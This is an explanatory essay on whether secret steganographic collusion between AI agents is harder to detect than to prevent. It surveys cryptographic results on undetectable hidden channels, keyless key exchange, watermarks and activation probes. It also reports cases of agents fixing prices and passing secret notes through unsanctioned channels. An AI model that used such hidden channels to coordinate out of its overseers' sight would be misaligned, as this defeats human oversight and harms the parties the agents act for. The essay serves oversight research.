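# Is Hidden Collusion Between AI Agents Harder to Detect Than to Prevent?

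## What it means to detect or to prevent hidden collusion

In hidden collusion, AI agents coordinate without their operators' authorisation and conceal it in messages that look like ordinary business. An AI agent here is a language model that books, buys or negotiates on someone's behalf with little supervision. Companies already let such agents negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

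PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes agents of different buyers that openly agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount, which exposes a company that deployed one of them to antitrust scrutiny. A lawyer can read an open agreement like this in the agents' messages, but agents could also hide one. Suppose the purchasing agents of two rival manufacturers buy from the same steel supplier and exchange routine messages about truck and dock schedules for shared freight. If there are eight equally natural ways to confirm a Tuesday delivery, and both agents associate each wording with a different price cap, then every confirmation conveys a cap along with the day. A compliance officer who reads the log would see only ordinary messages about freight.

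The officer can try to detect whether the agents are doing this, or prevent it by rewriting every confirmation in one standard form. Rewriting removes the choice among eight wordings, so the officer doesn't have to judge whether the agents' choices ever meant anything.

### The prisoners' problem and secret collusion

The standard model of this situation is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells can communicate only through messages that the warden's people carry. The warden lets a message through only if he can read all of it, so the prisoners have to hide their escape plan inside text that seems innocent. Hiding a message's existence is called steganography, whereas encryption hides only its content.

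Simmons's warden also hoped to forge or alter a message and pass it off as genuine, a motive that retellings often drop. The prisoners expected this and insisted on authenticating their messages, and Simmons found that the authentication itself could hide information. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later summarised the result: a message with *r* bits of authentication can use some of them to carry a hidden message without changing the open text. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the prisoners use 8 of those bits for the escape plan, the forger succeeds once in 4,096. Simmons added that, under quite reasonable conditions, even detecting that the hidden channel exists could be as hard as breaking the underlying cipher. Yvo Desmedt proposed an early means of prevention, an authentication system that provably leaves no room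 for such a channel.

For AI agents, the warden is an overseer, the person or program that watches or carries the messages. A passive overseer only reads the messages, while an active one may also change, delay, replace or block them. Work on computer networks uses the same division, and *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) lists a warden's possible tasks as auditing, detection, limitation and elimination. Limitation and elimination both count as prevention here.

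*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defines collusion as coordination between agents that departs from the rules the system's designer intended and so compromises the system's objectives. The collusion is secret when the agents use steganography to communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, and Motwani and colleagues point out that training toward a badly specified objective can be enough to produce secret collusion.

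Motwani and colleagues make the incentive explicit by splitting an agent's objective into a primary goal, such as profit, and side conditions, such as obeying the law. Colluding raises the score on the primary goal and getting caught lowers the score on the side conditions, so secret colluders get the gain without the penalty. If honest buying scores 10, colluding scores 14 and getting caught subtracts 6, then honest agents end with 10, open colluders with 8 and secret colluders with 14. Motwani and colleagues conclude that honesty always beats open collusion in this model, but that is true only if the penalty exceeds the gain. With a penalty of 3, open colluders would end with 11, more than honest agents but still less than secret colluders.

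### Some terms from cryptography

How hard either task is depends on what the overseer can compute, and cryptographers have a settled vocabulary for that.

A program runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length *n*, it takes at most about *n*^*c* steps for some fixed number *c*. With *n* = 100 and *c* = 3, that is a million steps, which take a millisecond at a billion steps a second. A program that tries every 100-bit key needs 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at the same speed. Cryptographers treat polynomial-time programs as those that an overseer or a pair of colluders can feasibly run.

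A quantity is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually drops below 1/*n*^*c* for every fixed *c*. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) used this definition to restate the prisoners' problem in computational terms. An edge over guessing of 1/*n*^3 is not negligible. At *n* = 100 it is only one in a million, but an overseer can repeat the test on a polynomial number of fresh transcripts and become nearly certain. An edge of 2^−100 remains useless after any feasible number of repetitions. Two sources of messages are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time program can tell them apart with more than a negligible edge.

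Min-entropy measures how unpredictable a message is, based on the probability of its most likely wording. It is *k* bits when that probability is 2^−*k*. Eight equally likely wordings have 3 bits. If an agent uses one wording half the time and spreads the other half over the remaining seven, the min-entropy falls to 1 bit. A fixed form letter has zero bits, so its text cannot carry a hidden message, though Hopper and colleagues note that the timing of emails could.

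A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Multiplying primes is the usual candidate. Computing that 53 times 61 is 3,233 takes one multiplication, but finding 53 from 3,233 by trying the primes in order takes sixteen divisions, and the number of divisions grows rapidly as the primes get longer. Most of cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, and so do the proofs that a polynomial-time reader can fail to notice hidden messages.

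### Detection as a guessing game

The natural way to define detection is as a game. A coin toss decides whether the overseer receives a transcript from honest agents or from colluding ones. The overseer examines it and either flags it or does not. Its advantage is the gap between two rates:

advantage = | Pr(flag, given collusion) − Pr(flag, given honesty) |

An overseer that flags 70% of colluding transcripts and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.6 and guesses right 80% of the time. Detection is impossible in the cryptographic sense when every polynomial-time overseer has a negligible advantage.

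In Hopper and colleagues' version of the game, the warden may draw as many samples of honest traffic as it likes and then choose the hidden text that the prisoner has to send. Because the warden has these advantages, a proof that it still fails is stronger. A real overseer usually has fewer advantages, and may not even have a clean sample of honest traffic.

Under this definition, a monitor can also make few errors of one kind and still have no advantage. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) ran 50 simulated markets under five conditions, ranging from no collusion to a private code in the first letter of one seller's messages. A monitor that read only that seller's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, so it had no false positives but also zero advantage. A monitor that read every seller's messages flagged 9 of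 the 10 markets without collusion, so its rate of flagging markets with collusion could be at most 10 percentage points higher.

The game must also specify what the overseer is trying to detect. Denamganaï separates collusion in plain words, collusion through a private code, and collusion through shared incentives alone, where the agents' rewards align and their messages stay neutral. An overseer may want to know whether the agents are sending hidden messages or whether they are colluding by any route. The answers differ when the agents collude through incentives alone, because they are then colluding without hidden messages. An overseer with access to the agents' internal states or later actions plays the same game with more evidence, and may detect collusion that an overseer who sees only messages cannot.

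### Prevention as a bound, and the price of silence

A countermeasure is anything the overseer does to all the traffic alike. It prevents hidden collusion, up to a stated level, if it meets two conditions. First, no pair of colluders running in polynomial time gains more than some small amount over what the same agents could achieve without hidden messages. Second, honest agents keep at least a required share of the usefulness they had before. For the freight agents, the overseer might accept a gain of at most 1,000 euros a month from hidden price signals and require that 95% of honest deliveries still go through as arranged.

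Computer scientists define defences against other attacks on AI systems in a similar way. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study inputs that an attacker crafts to make a model err. They require a defence to always answer natural inputs correctly. Against each attacker, it must also either answer the crafted inputs mostly correctly or flag them at a noticeably different rate from natural ones. The defender must commit to one defence, which must then withstand every attacker within the resource bound. This order carries over to collusion. Showing that some defence could beat each attacker, with a different defence chosen for each if necessary, is a much weaker result. An overseer whose filter stops the code that agents used last month has shown only something of this weaker kind.

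Prevention would be trivial if it did not also have to keep the agents useful. The overseer could cut the line between the two purchasing agents, which would stop the hidden price signals with no computation but would also stop the agents from sharing freight. Hopper and colleagues describe a subtler method that also sacrifices usefulness. A warden with unlimited power to alter messages could replace each one with a fresh random draw from the cover distribution, the probabilities with which an honest agent would send each possible message. The resulting traffic would look perfectly normal and every hidden message would be destroyed, but a confirmation for Tuesday might arrive as a confirmation for Friday. For this reason they limit what their active warden may change. Wartime censors in Europe risked more damage to legitimate messages, and in many cases deleted innocent-looking sentences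 or whole paragraphs at random.

Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, turned the usefulness condition into a design rule called "minimal requisite fidelity", a level of accuracy low enough to destroy covert communication but still acceptable to users. They built an active warden for internet traffic, where published specifications define which parts of a packet must arrive intact, and concluded that it can completely eliminate certain hidden channels. They observed that the limit is much harder to determine for images because it depends on human perception. Like images, ordinary prose between agents has no specification that defines what must be preserved.

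Even cutting off communication prevents less collusion than it seems to if the overseer defines communication too narrowly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight seller agents with identical wholesale costs each sought their own profit. With a private back-channel, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, which was also a channel but was necessary for honest selling.

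### From detection to prevention, and not back

An overseer with a good detector can also use it to prevent collusion. The overseer holds each exchange, runs the detector on it, and blocks the exchange if the detector flags it. Suppose the detector flags 1% of honest exchanges and misses 5% of colluding ones, whichever code the colluders choose. Honest agents then complete 99% of their exchanges. If a hidden price signal is worth at most 10,000 euros to the colluders, their average gain per exchange drops to at most 500 euros. The only extra computing is running the detector and reading its result, so prevention can take hardly any more computing time than accurate detection.

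This argument holds only if the overseer can hold messages, which a passive overseer cannot do, and if the detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate are both small. A detector can beat guessing and still fail the second condition. For example, one that flags 11% of colluding exchanges and 10% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.01, but blocking every exchange it flags would stop only 11% of the collusion while also blocking 10% of honest exchanges. The overseer could pool verdicts on the same pair of agents, but it would need about 20,000 independent exchanges to bring both error rates down to 1%, and the colluders would profit in the meantime. Blocking also leaks a little information, because a sender that can trigger a block on purpose can use it as a signal. Expelling an agent at its first block would prevent most of this signalling, but it would also expel honest agents, after 100 exchanges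 on average if the false-alarm rate is 1%.

The acceptable false alarm rate depends on how rare collusion is. If one exchange in a thousand is collusive, a detector that catches 70% of collusive exchanges and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones produces about 143 false alarms for each collusive exchange it catches.

Conversely, an overseer may be able to prevent collusion that it can't detect, as the eight wordings show. Suppose that honest agents use each wording equally often, and that colluders scramble their choice with random numbers only they share, so that each wording still appears one time in eight, independently of everything else in the log. Honest and colluding logs then have exactly the same distribution, so even an overseer with unlimited computing power has zero advantage in telling them apart. If the overseer replaces every wording with the standard one, the partner receives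 the delivery day but no information about price, and honest freight coordination is unaffected. The overseer still can't tell whether these two agents ever colluded.

Rewriting the message blocks the code only because the exact wording didn't matter to the task. A code in the choice of delivery day would survive, since the message has to convey the day. Still, prevention without detection is not limited to toy examples. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), subtitled "Backdoor Removal without Detection", addresses backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model and can set off at will.

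Rewriting messages occasionally exposes a code by accident. In the Second World War, a US postal censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased. More careful colluders would not reveal their code this way.

### Four meanings of "harder"

Whether hidden collusion is harder to detect than to prevent depends on what the overseer is short of.

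The cryptographic theorems concern computing time. They can show that no efficient program detects a hidden message, in settings where a quick rewriting step destroys it. Prevention has its clearest advantage on this measure, because of the blocking argument and because it can be applied without first detecting a message.

An overseer may also know too little about the agents. Classical detection compares a suspect message with the cover distribution, but Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that nobody has one for the reasoning of language models. Building one would be circular, because the overseer must already know which texts are harmless to collect a sample of them. What counts as normal also varies between models and training methods. Prevention instead requires knowing which differences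 between messages the honest task depends on. Motwani and colleagues describe an agent that orders its tasks according to outside events that the overseer cannot see. The order might be a code or sensible scheduling, so an overseer that shuffles it to be safe may spoil the work.

A passive overseer can work from copies of the messages, but rewriting or blocking messages also requires trusting an intermediary who has the power to alter them. Simmons's prisoners authenticated their letters because they feared such a carrier. Two rival manufacturers have the same reason to worry, since a broker allowed to reword a delivery confirmation could also change a price. If their agents sign messages to guard against this, even honest rewriting invalidates the signatures. Designs that route all messages through a mediator require the same trust.

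Lost usefulness is the drawback that honest users notice. Motwani and colleagues report that paraphrasing messages often lowers the agents' performance on their task, and it adds delay. Detection also reduces usefulness, because false alarms interrupt legitimate work. A defense that is easy by other measures can do badly on this one. Cutting off communication between the agents takes no computing and no knowledge of the agents, but it makes the channel useless.

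### What only detection supplies

However well prevention works, the overseer does not learn from it which agents tried to collude. In the incentive model of Motwani and colleagues, agents are penalised only if they are caught. If the overseer only neutralises hidden messages, the colluders face no penalty for a failed attempt and can try another channel.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when agents under evaluation sent each other messages through an unsanctioned channel. Fortune reported in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) that the company found the messages and shut the channel in early July, but Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI cleared the original message board without detecting it. The agents still had a use for a channel, and in both accounts they set up another.

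Knowing which agent tried to collude also matters afterwards, because the company behind a price-fixing agent may end up in a separate dispute with its AI supplier over who should have prevented the agreement, as PYMNTS notes. A log of uniformly rewritten messages gives neither side much evidence. Detecting a coded message may not be enough for the dispute either, because it implicates the sender, but an innocent agent can receive such a message and never notice the code. Denamganaï therefore tests whether the supposed partner reacts to the exact wording of a message more than an uninvolved agent does in the same position, which gives the overseer evidence about the receiver as well.

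## Why reading the messages can fail to reveal a hidden one

No reader can detect the hidden message when the freight agents scramble their choice of wording with shared random numbers, because each of the eight wordings appears exactly as often as in honest traffic. In ordinary prose, however, some wordings are more common than others, and what an agent writes next depends on everything written before. Whether colluders can escape notice there depends on how closely they can imitate honest messages and how much computing power the overseer can use to look for the difference.

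### Measuring the gap between honest and colluding messages

Christian Cachin proposed the standard measure in 1998. Let C(x) be the probability that an honest agent sends message x, and S(x) the probability that a colluding agent sends it. The relative entropy between the two, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log₂( C(x) / S(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible messages. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In Cachin's terms a scheme is ε-secure against a passive overseer if D is below ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

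Suppose the freight agents do not scramble. They signal one price cap half the time, so its wording makes up half of their confirmations, and each of the other seven wordings appears one time in fourteen. Honest agents use all eight equally. The relative entropy is then about 0.46 bits per message. An overseer who flags every message with the favoured wording flags 50% of colluding messages and 12.5% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.375. Relative entropy adds up over independent messages, reaching about 9 bits after 20 confirmations. An overseer who flags every pair of agents that used the favoured wording at least six times in those 20 will wrongly flag 3% of honest pairs and miss 2% of colluding ones.

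The measure is useful because it limits every detector, including those not yet invented. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) explains that no computation on the messages can increase the statistical difference between the two cases. By a standard inequality, the overseer's advantage is at most √(0.35D), so if D is 0.01 bits for a whole conversation, no reader of that conversation can have an advantage above 0.06.

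### Perfect imitation

No reader can detect colluders who bring D down to zero. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a scheme does this, and so is perfectly secure, if and only if it comes from a kind of table called a coupling. The table has a row for each possible hidden message and a column for each ordinary one, and each cell holds the probability that the two occur together. Each row must add up to the probability of its hidden message, which is the same for every row because the colluders encrypt the message first. Each column must add up to the probability that an honest agent sends that ordinary message.

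The overseer sees which column occurred but never which row, and the column totals are by definition the honest probabilities. In this case, even an overseer with unlimited computing power can't detect a hidden message from the visible ones any better than by tossing a coin.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved that, among perfectly secure schemes, the one that conveys the most hidden information uses the coupling with the lowest joint entropy. Finding that coupling exactly is NP-hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum entropy. The researchers tested such a scheme on text from the language model GPT-2, on synthetic speech and on generated images. The estimated divergence was about the size of the computer's rounding errors, while three earlier methods produced divergences many orders of magnitude larger. The theorem applies to any model that generates text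 piece by piece from known probabilities, including current language models, which are much larger than GPT-2.

The colluders must exchange a secret key beforehand. Perfect security requires one fresh random key bit for each hidden bit, so a thousand price signals of 3 bits each use only 375 bytes of key. The colluders also need computing time, and *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) criticizes the 2022 scheme for using too much. The scheme's work per word fragment grows slightly faster than the model's vocabulary, reaching about 800,000 elementary steps for a vocabulary of 50,000. It also sometimes garbles the hidden message. These problems inconvenience the colluders but don't help a reader detect the message.

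A more serious condition is that the colluders must know the cover distribution exactly. In some mathematical settings they need to know less. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) treats sources in which each symbol depends only on the previous *k*, and there the colluders need to know only *k*. But the same paper shows that some assumption about the source is unavoidable, and prose has no convenient *k* because a sentence can depend on one written pages earlier. Ker, writing about photographs, asked whether anyone could realistically know the exact distribution of honest covers, and how one could ever be sure that a scheme in use was perfect.

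For AI agents the answer is different, and I think this is the most important change since the theory's early days.

An agent's cover distribution is the list of probabilities its language model computes before picking each word, so whoever runs the model can read the distribution exactly. The colluders still have to imitate the model an honest agent would have used, with the same instructions and settings. A language model also doesn't normally control the random draw that picks its next word, so the encoding requires an operator, or a program the agent can run, with access to that draw.

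### Why an efficient detector would break a cipher

Hopper and colleagues aimed for a weaker guarantee that works with a short, reusable key. Their proof relies on pseudorandom functions, which compute their outputs from a short secret key. No polynomial-time program that can query such a function has more than a negligible advantage in distinguishing it from a truly random function, which assigns each input an output by coin toss.

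Hopper and colleagues describe a scheme in which a keyed function assigns a hidden bit to every message an honest agent might send, and the sender uses those bits to choose among honest candidates. They prove that no efficient overseer can notice.

If the function were truly random, each candidate's bit would be a coin toss, independent of its wording. Choosing by that bit would favour no wording over another, so the messages sent would have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, and every detector would have zero advantage.

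Suppose colluders use the keyed function, and an efficient detector flags 60% of their transcripts and 50% of honest ones. A tester could use that detector to distinguish the keyed function from a truly random one. The tester produces messages with an unknown function, as a colluder would, and runs the detector on them. The detector flags the messages 60% of the time if the function is the keyed one, but only 50% of the time if it is truly random, because the messages are then distributed like honest ones. The tester therefore has the same advantage as the detector, 0.1, and its running time is the detector's plus the time needed to produce the messages. No efficient tester can do this for a pseudorandom function, so no such detector exists.

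Cryptographers call this a reduction and have used similar ones to show that some backdoors in models are undetectable. Pseudorandom functions exist if and only if one-way functions do, so the theorem's only hardness assumption is that one-way functions exist.

An overseer with unlimited time, by contrast, could try every key and, given a long enough conversation, find the one under which the hidden text makes sense. With a 100-bit key, this is the same 40-trillion-year search as before, so this method of detection is impractical.

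Hopper and colleagues also proved a converse. For programs that can sample honest messages at will, secure steganography requires one-way functions. Suppose a 100-bit key hides 10,000 random bits. To an efficient reader, the visible messages look unrelated to the hidden bits, but anyone who has the messages lacks only the 100-bit key needed to recover them. This gap between apparent and real randomness can be used to build a pseudorandom generator, and hence a one-way function. *Provable Secure Universal Steganography of Optimal Rate* (Berndt and Liśkiewicz, 2016) later qualified this result by showing that provably secure steganography does not necessarily imply one-way functions.

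The theorem applies to colluders who carry out the scheme without mistakes. It shows that no detector can catch every possible code, but it does not show how many real agents use codes that a competent reader would catch.

### Watermarks and the holder of the key

Developers can use the same mathematics to watermark their own models' text, hiding a signal in it that identifies which model produced it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, call a watermark undetectable if no polynomial-time program without the key has more than a negligible advantage in telling the watermarked model from the original. The program may send the model as many prompts as it has time for and base each one on earlier answers. Users therefore cannot observe any loss of quality, since an observable loss would reveal the watermark. Christ and colleagues built such watermarks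 assuming only that one-way functions exist.

Christ and colleagues' watermark can only exist where the model had a choice. They measure this by empirical entropy, which is higher the more improbable the output was. If a model writes 100 words and gave each a probability of one in four, the text has 200 bits of empirical entropy. A recitation of the alphabet has almost none, because the model had almost no alternative at any point, and a watermark there would have to change the answer. They show that some such condition is necessary. Their detector works on any text that contains an unbroken stretch with enough empirical entropy, and they found that empirical entropy grows roughly in line with length, so longer passages usually have enough. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) describes an undetectable watermark that also survives cropping and a constant rate of random word changes.

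The holder of a watermark's key can detect what nobody else can. Suppose a model writes a text with 200 places where two words are equally likely, and the watermark uses a pseudorandom bit to choose between them each time. Without the key, the choices look like 200 coin tosses. The key holder can recompute the bits and compare them with the text, which takes no more computing power than anyone else has. A watermarked text matches the bits in all 200 places, while an unrelated text matches in about 100 and has a 2^−200 chance of matching in all of them.

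A watermark conveys only that a certain model wrote the text. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) extends the method to arbitrary hidden messages, again with a proof that nobody without the key can distinguish the altered responses from the original model's. Colluders could therefore use a tool meant for developers, and an overseer reading their responses would need their key to detect the hidden message.

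An overseer that also developed the model may hold its watermark key. With that key it can verify that its model wrote a confirmation, but not that two agents are fixing prices, because colluders would use their own key. The overseer's chances are better if one company runs both agents and keeps their memory, files and program logs. If the colluders' key is among these records, the overseer can decode the messages as easily as the intended receiver. In Hopper and colleagues' model, the warden already knows everything about the scheme except the key. Even perfect schemes can be exposed by evidence outside the messages. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, which announces work by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, warns that somebody might find the steganography app on a user's phone.

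Rival manufacturers would not let each other, or the broker who carries their messages, read their agents' memories. The broker would therefore see only the messages, like the reader in the theorems.

### Agents that have never shared a secret

Those agents may never have had a chance to agree on a key. Von Ahn and Hopper (2004), in *Public-Key Steganography*, note that information-theoretic security is impossible between parties with no shared secret, because an overseer with unlimited computing power can work out anything the receiver could learn from the messages. However, they also gave the first provably secure protocols for agreeing on a key inside innocent-looking messages. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and apply to an overseer with limited computing power.

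*Undetectable Conversations between AI Agents via Pseudorandom Noise-Resilient Key Exchange* (Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2026) proves that two language-model agents that start with no shared secret can establish a key and then hold a hidden conversation, while their visible transcript stays computationally indistinguishable from an honest one. This holds even if the overseer knows both models, the protocol and each agent's private instructions. It also holds when the messages are short and each depends on everything said before.

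The theorem's three main assumptions are that the overseer is passive, that enough of the individual messages have min-entropy above some fixed constant, and that certain problems of the kind used in public-key cryptography are hard. The third is, as far as anyone knows, a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The second is the notable advance, because earlier results needed the unpredictability of each message to grow with the desired level of security, which would exclude most one-line delivery confirmations. Here, a long series of short messages, each with a little freedom in its wording, is enough.

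Both agents must still follow the same protocol, so a purchasing agent cannot set up a hidden conversation with a partner that doesn't know to look for one. But the protocol can be public, so agents could learn it from common training data or from their operators without having shared a secret.

Agents that a passive reader cannot catch are still vulnerable while they establish a secret key if the overseer can change a small part of what they send. *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) shows that when no secret key protects a hidden channel, as during key exchange, the number of errors needed to derail it grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 errors in a cover of 10,000 elements (1%) and 1,000 in a cover of a million (0.1%). Spreading the exchange over more traffic therefore lets the overseer disrupt it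 by changing a smaller fraction of that traffic.

### How much room the messages leave

All of these results require messages that an honest agent could have worded in more than one way. Hopper and colleagues proved that colluders who hide more bits than the min-entropy of their messages can be detected. For example, suppose a message has many possible wordings and the most common has a probability of one in eight, which makes the min-entropy 3 bits. If the colluders use the message to convey one of 16 equally likely signals, each wording can stand for only one signal under a given key. The most common wording can therefore appear at most one time in 16, half as often as in honest traffic, and an overseer who counts how often each wording appears will notice.

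The entropy of real channels varies widely. In the experiments by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, the synthetic speech had only 0.35 bits of entropy per generated element, so a thousand elements can hide at most about 350 bits on average. A channel of uniform random noise with 40 possible values had 5.32 bits per element. If an agent always picks its model's most probable next word, its output has no entropy once its input is fixed. An overseer who has the model and the input can then rerun the model and see any departure from the expected output.

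Hopper and colleagues bound how much hidden information can get past an active overseer, who may change each message within agreed limits, such as keeping the delivery day. Different messages can be changed into the same text. For each text the overseer might deliver, the messages it could have come from have a total probability under honest communication, and δ is the largest such total. If δ is 1, the overseer can always deliver the same text, so no hidden information gets through. If δ is below 1, hidden communication is possible when the parties can efficiently sample honest messages, but a scheme that has to work against every overseer with that δ cannot reliably convey more than log₂(1/δ) bits per message.

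Suppose the freight overseer may reword a confirmation freely but must preserve the day, and the five weekdays are equally likely. Then δ is one fifth and the limit is about 2.3 bits per message, all of it in the choice of day, because rewording removes the 3 bits in the wording.

### Imperfect imitation and the square root law

Hopper and colleagues call the source of honest samples the weakest point of all their constructions. Their proofs assume that the sender can return to the same point in a conversation and draw a fresh, independent message as often as it likes. A human correspondent can't do this, because the first attempt at a sentence influences the second, and they warn that a real warden would exploit this dependence. A language model makes such sampling easy, because the sender can restart it from the same text any number of times.

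Colluders must be able to imitate honest messages to hide among them securely. Hopper and colleagues proved that any secure scheme that works without outside access to honest messages contains an efficient program for imitating them. AI agents might lack this ability if their operator copied a slightly different version of the model or does not know what private instructions the honest agent would have had.

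When colluders imitate honest messages imperfectly, evidence of the signal accumulates over many messages. For example, every freight confirmation might include a choice between "Tuesday" and "Tues.", and honest agents might write the full word half the time, while colluders using the choice for a hidden signal write it 70% of the time. Over 10,000 confirmations, an honest agent would write the full word about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. If the colluders use 250 of those confirmations, the expected count rises by 250 × 0.2 = 50, or one standard deviation. An overseer who sets the threshold halfway between the two expected counts will be wrong about 31% of the time, whether or not the agents are colluding.

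Suppose the agents now exchange a million confirmations, a hundred times as many as before. The standard deviation grows only to 500, so the colluders can use 2,500 confirmations for hidden signals at the same risk of detection, which is only ten times as many as before. If they keep to their old rate of one in 40, they use 25,000, the count rises by ten standard deviations, and the overseer will be wrong less than once in a million.

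Ker's theorem, a form of the square root law, covers *n* independent elements of which the hidden message affects *m* on average, with the affected elements following a different distribution. If *m* grows faster than √*n*, some detector reaches any desired accuracy once *n* is large enough, but if *m* grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than random guessing. This follows from Cachin's measure, relative entropy. A small change in frequency of size *m*/*n* adds relative entropy in proportion to its square, so the total over *n* elements is proportional to *m*²/*n*.

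*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before, provided that the changes are independent of each other. Experiments on detecting hidden messages in images have found the same relationship. Ker adds that colluders can reach even the square-root limit only if their secret key grows at least in proportion to the hidden message.

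The law is not universal. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends caution about such results because they depend on which hiding methods one regards as realistic. In some models the safe amount grows a little faster than √*n*, and in others it grows in direct proportion to *n*. The perfectly secure codes in Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* achieve proportional growth, as do the schemes of Hopper and colleagues. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) treats the law as a rule of thumb for imperfect schemes and accepts that perfect ones do not follow it. A longer log therefore helps an overseer detect collusion between AI agents when the agents have only an approximation of the model they are imitating, but not when they have the exact model.

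Even then the overseer needs to know what honest traffic looks like. In the example, colluders who use one confirmation in 40 raise the frequency of "Tuesday" from 50% to 50.5%. If the overseer knows only that honest agents write "Tuesday" between 49% and 51% of the time, a million confirmations help no more than a hundred, because a longer log doesn't narrow that range. The overseer also has to combine evidence from many messages without knowing which ones the colluders used. In 2010, Ker listed finding good strategies for this as an open problem.

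### If the cryptography fails

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. Computational results about hidden messages therefore depend on the assumption that they exist, and in practice colluders must rely on a particular function they believe is hard to invert. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms.

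A break in one function exposes only the schemes built on it, and colluders can switch to another function. But an overseer who kept the logs could still test the messages already sent, and might discover years later that two purchasing agents had been fixing prices. If the agents had used a perfectly secure scheme with a key as long as the hidden message, the break would not make the old logs any more informative.

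## Detecting collusion from agents' internal states and from outcomes

The proofs that an efficient detector would break a cipher apply only to detectors that read only the transcript. The tester in those proofs can produce the colluders' messages without the key, but not the internal state of a model that has the key. The proofs also don't cover what happens after the messages arrive. If the freight agents fix prices, their bids for steel must differ from their honest bids for the collusion to achieve anything. But no theorem guarantees that internal states and outcomes provide enough evidence to detect collusion.

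### Probes on the agents' activations

While a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the model, such as whether it is colluding. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a probe on every agent in a group and combined the scores.

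They trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, law and hiring. Four agents discuss two options and vote. In the collusive version, two of them have secret instructions to push the worse option, and they agree on tactics in a private channel before the public discussion starts. Rose and colleagues kept the 36 collusive runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination. Training finds the direction *d* in the space of activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is then

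s = z · d,

where *z* is the agent's standardised activations. A higher score means that its internal state looks more like a colluder's.

The overseer still has to turn four scores into one verdict without knowing who might be colluding. One method takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the split is 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. If an unusual topic pushes all four scores to about 3, the highest score still looks alarming, but the split is close to zero. Rose and colleagues tried three more methods, one of which ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. They know of no test that is best for every size of colluding group and every strength of signal.

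They then applied the probes, without retraining, to tasks nothing like a committee. In six families of new tasks, pairs of agents tried, for example, to slip flawed code past reviewers, talk up a stock or slant a news story. In the remaining task, a blackjack game, one player counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. The pair invented a new secret code before each of the 20 games.

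Rose and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows the best and worst of the five methods for each model.

| Model | New tasks, best | New tasks, worst | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
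| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The "best" columns overstate how well the approach would work in practice, because an overseer has to choose a method before knowing which one will work. Comparing the agents' activations was the best method in blackjack for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for DeepSeek-R1.

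AUROC also doesn't show how a detector performs when false alarms have to be rare. On the new tasks, the best method for Llama-3.1-70B caught only 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one run in a thousand were collusive, that would mean about 26 false alarms for every collusive run caught. The 38% is itself uncertain because the test included only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would be a rate of almost 3%.

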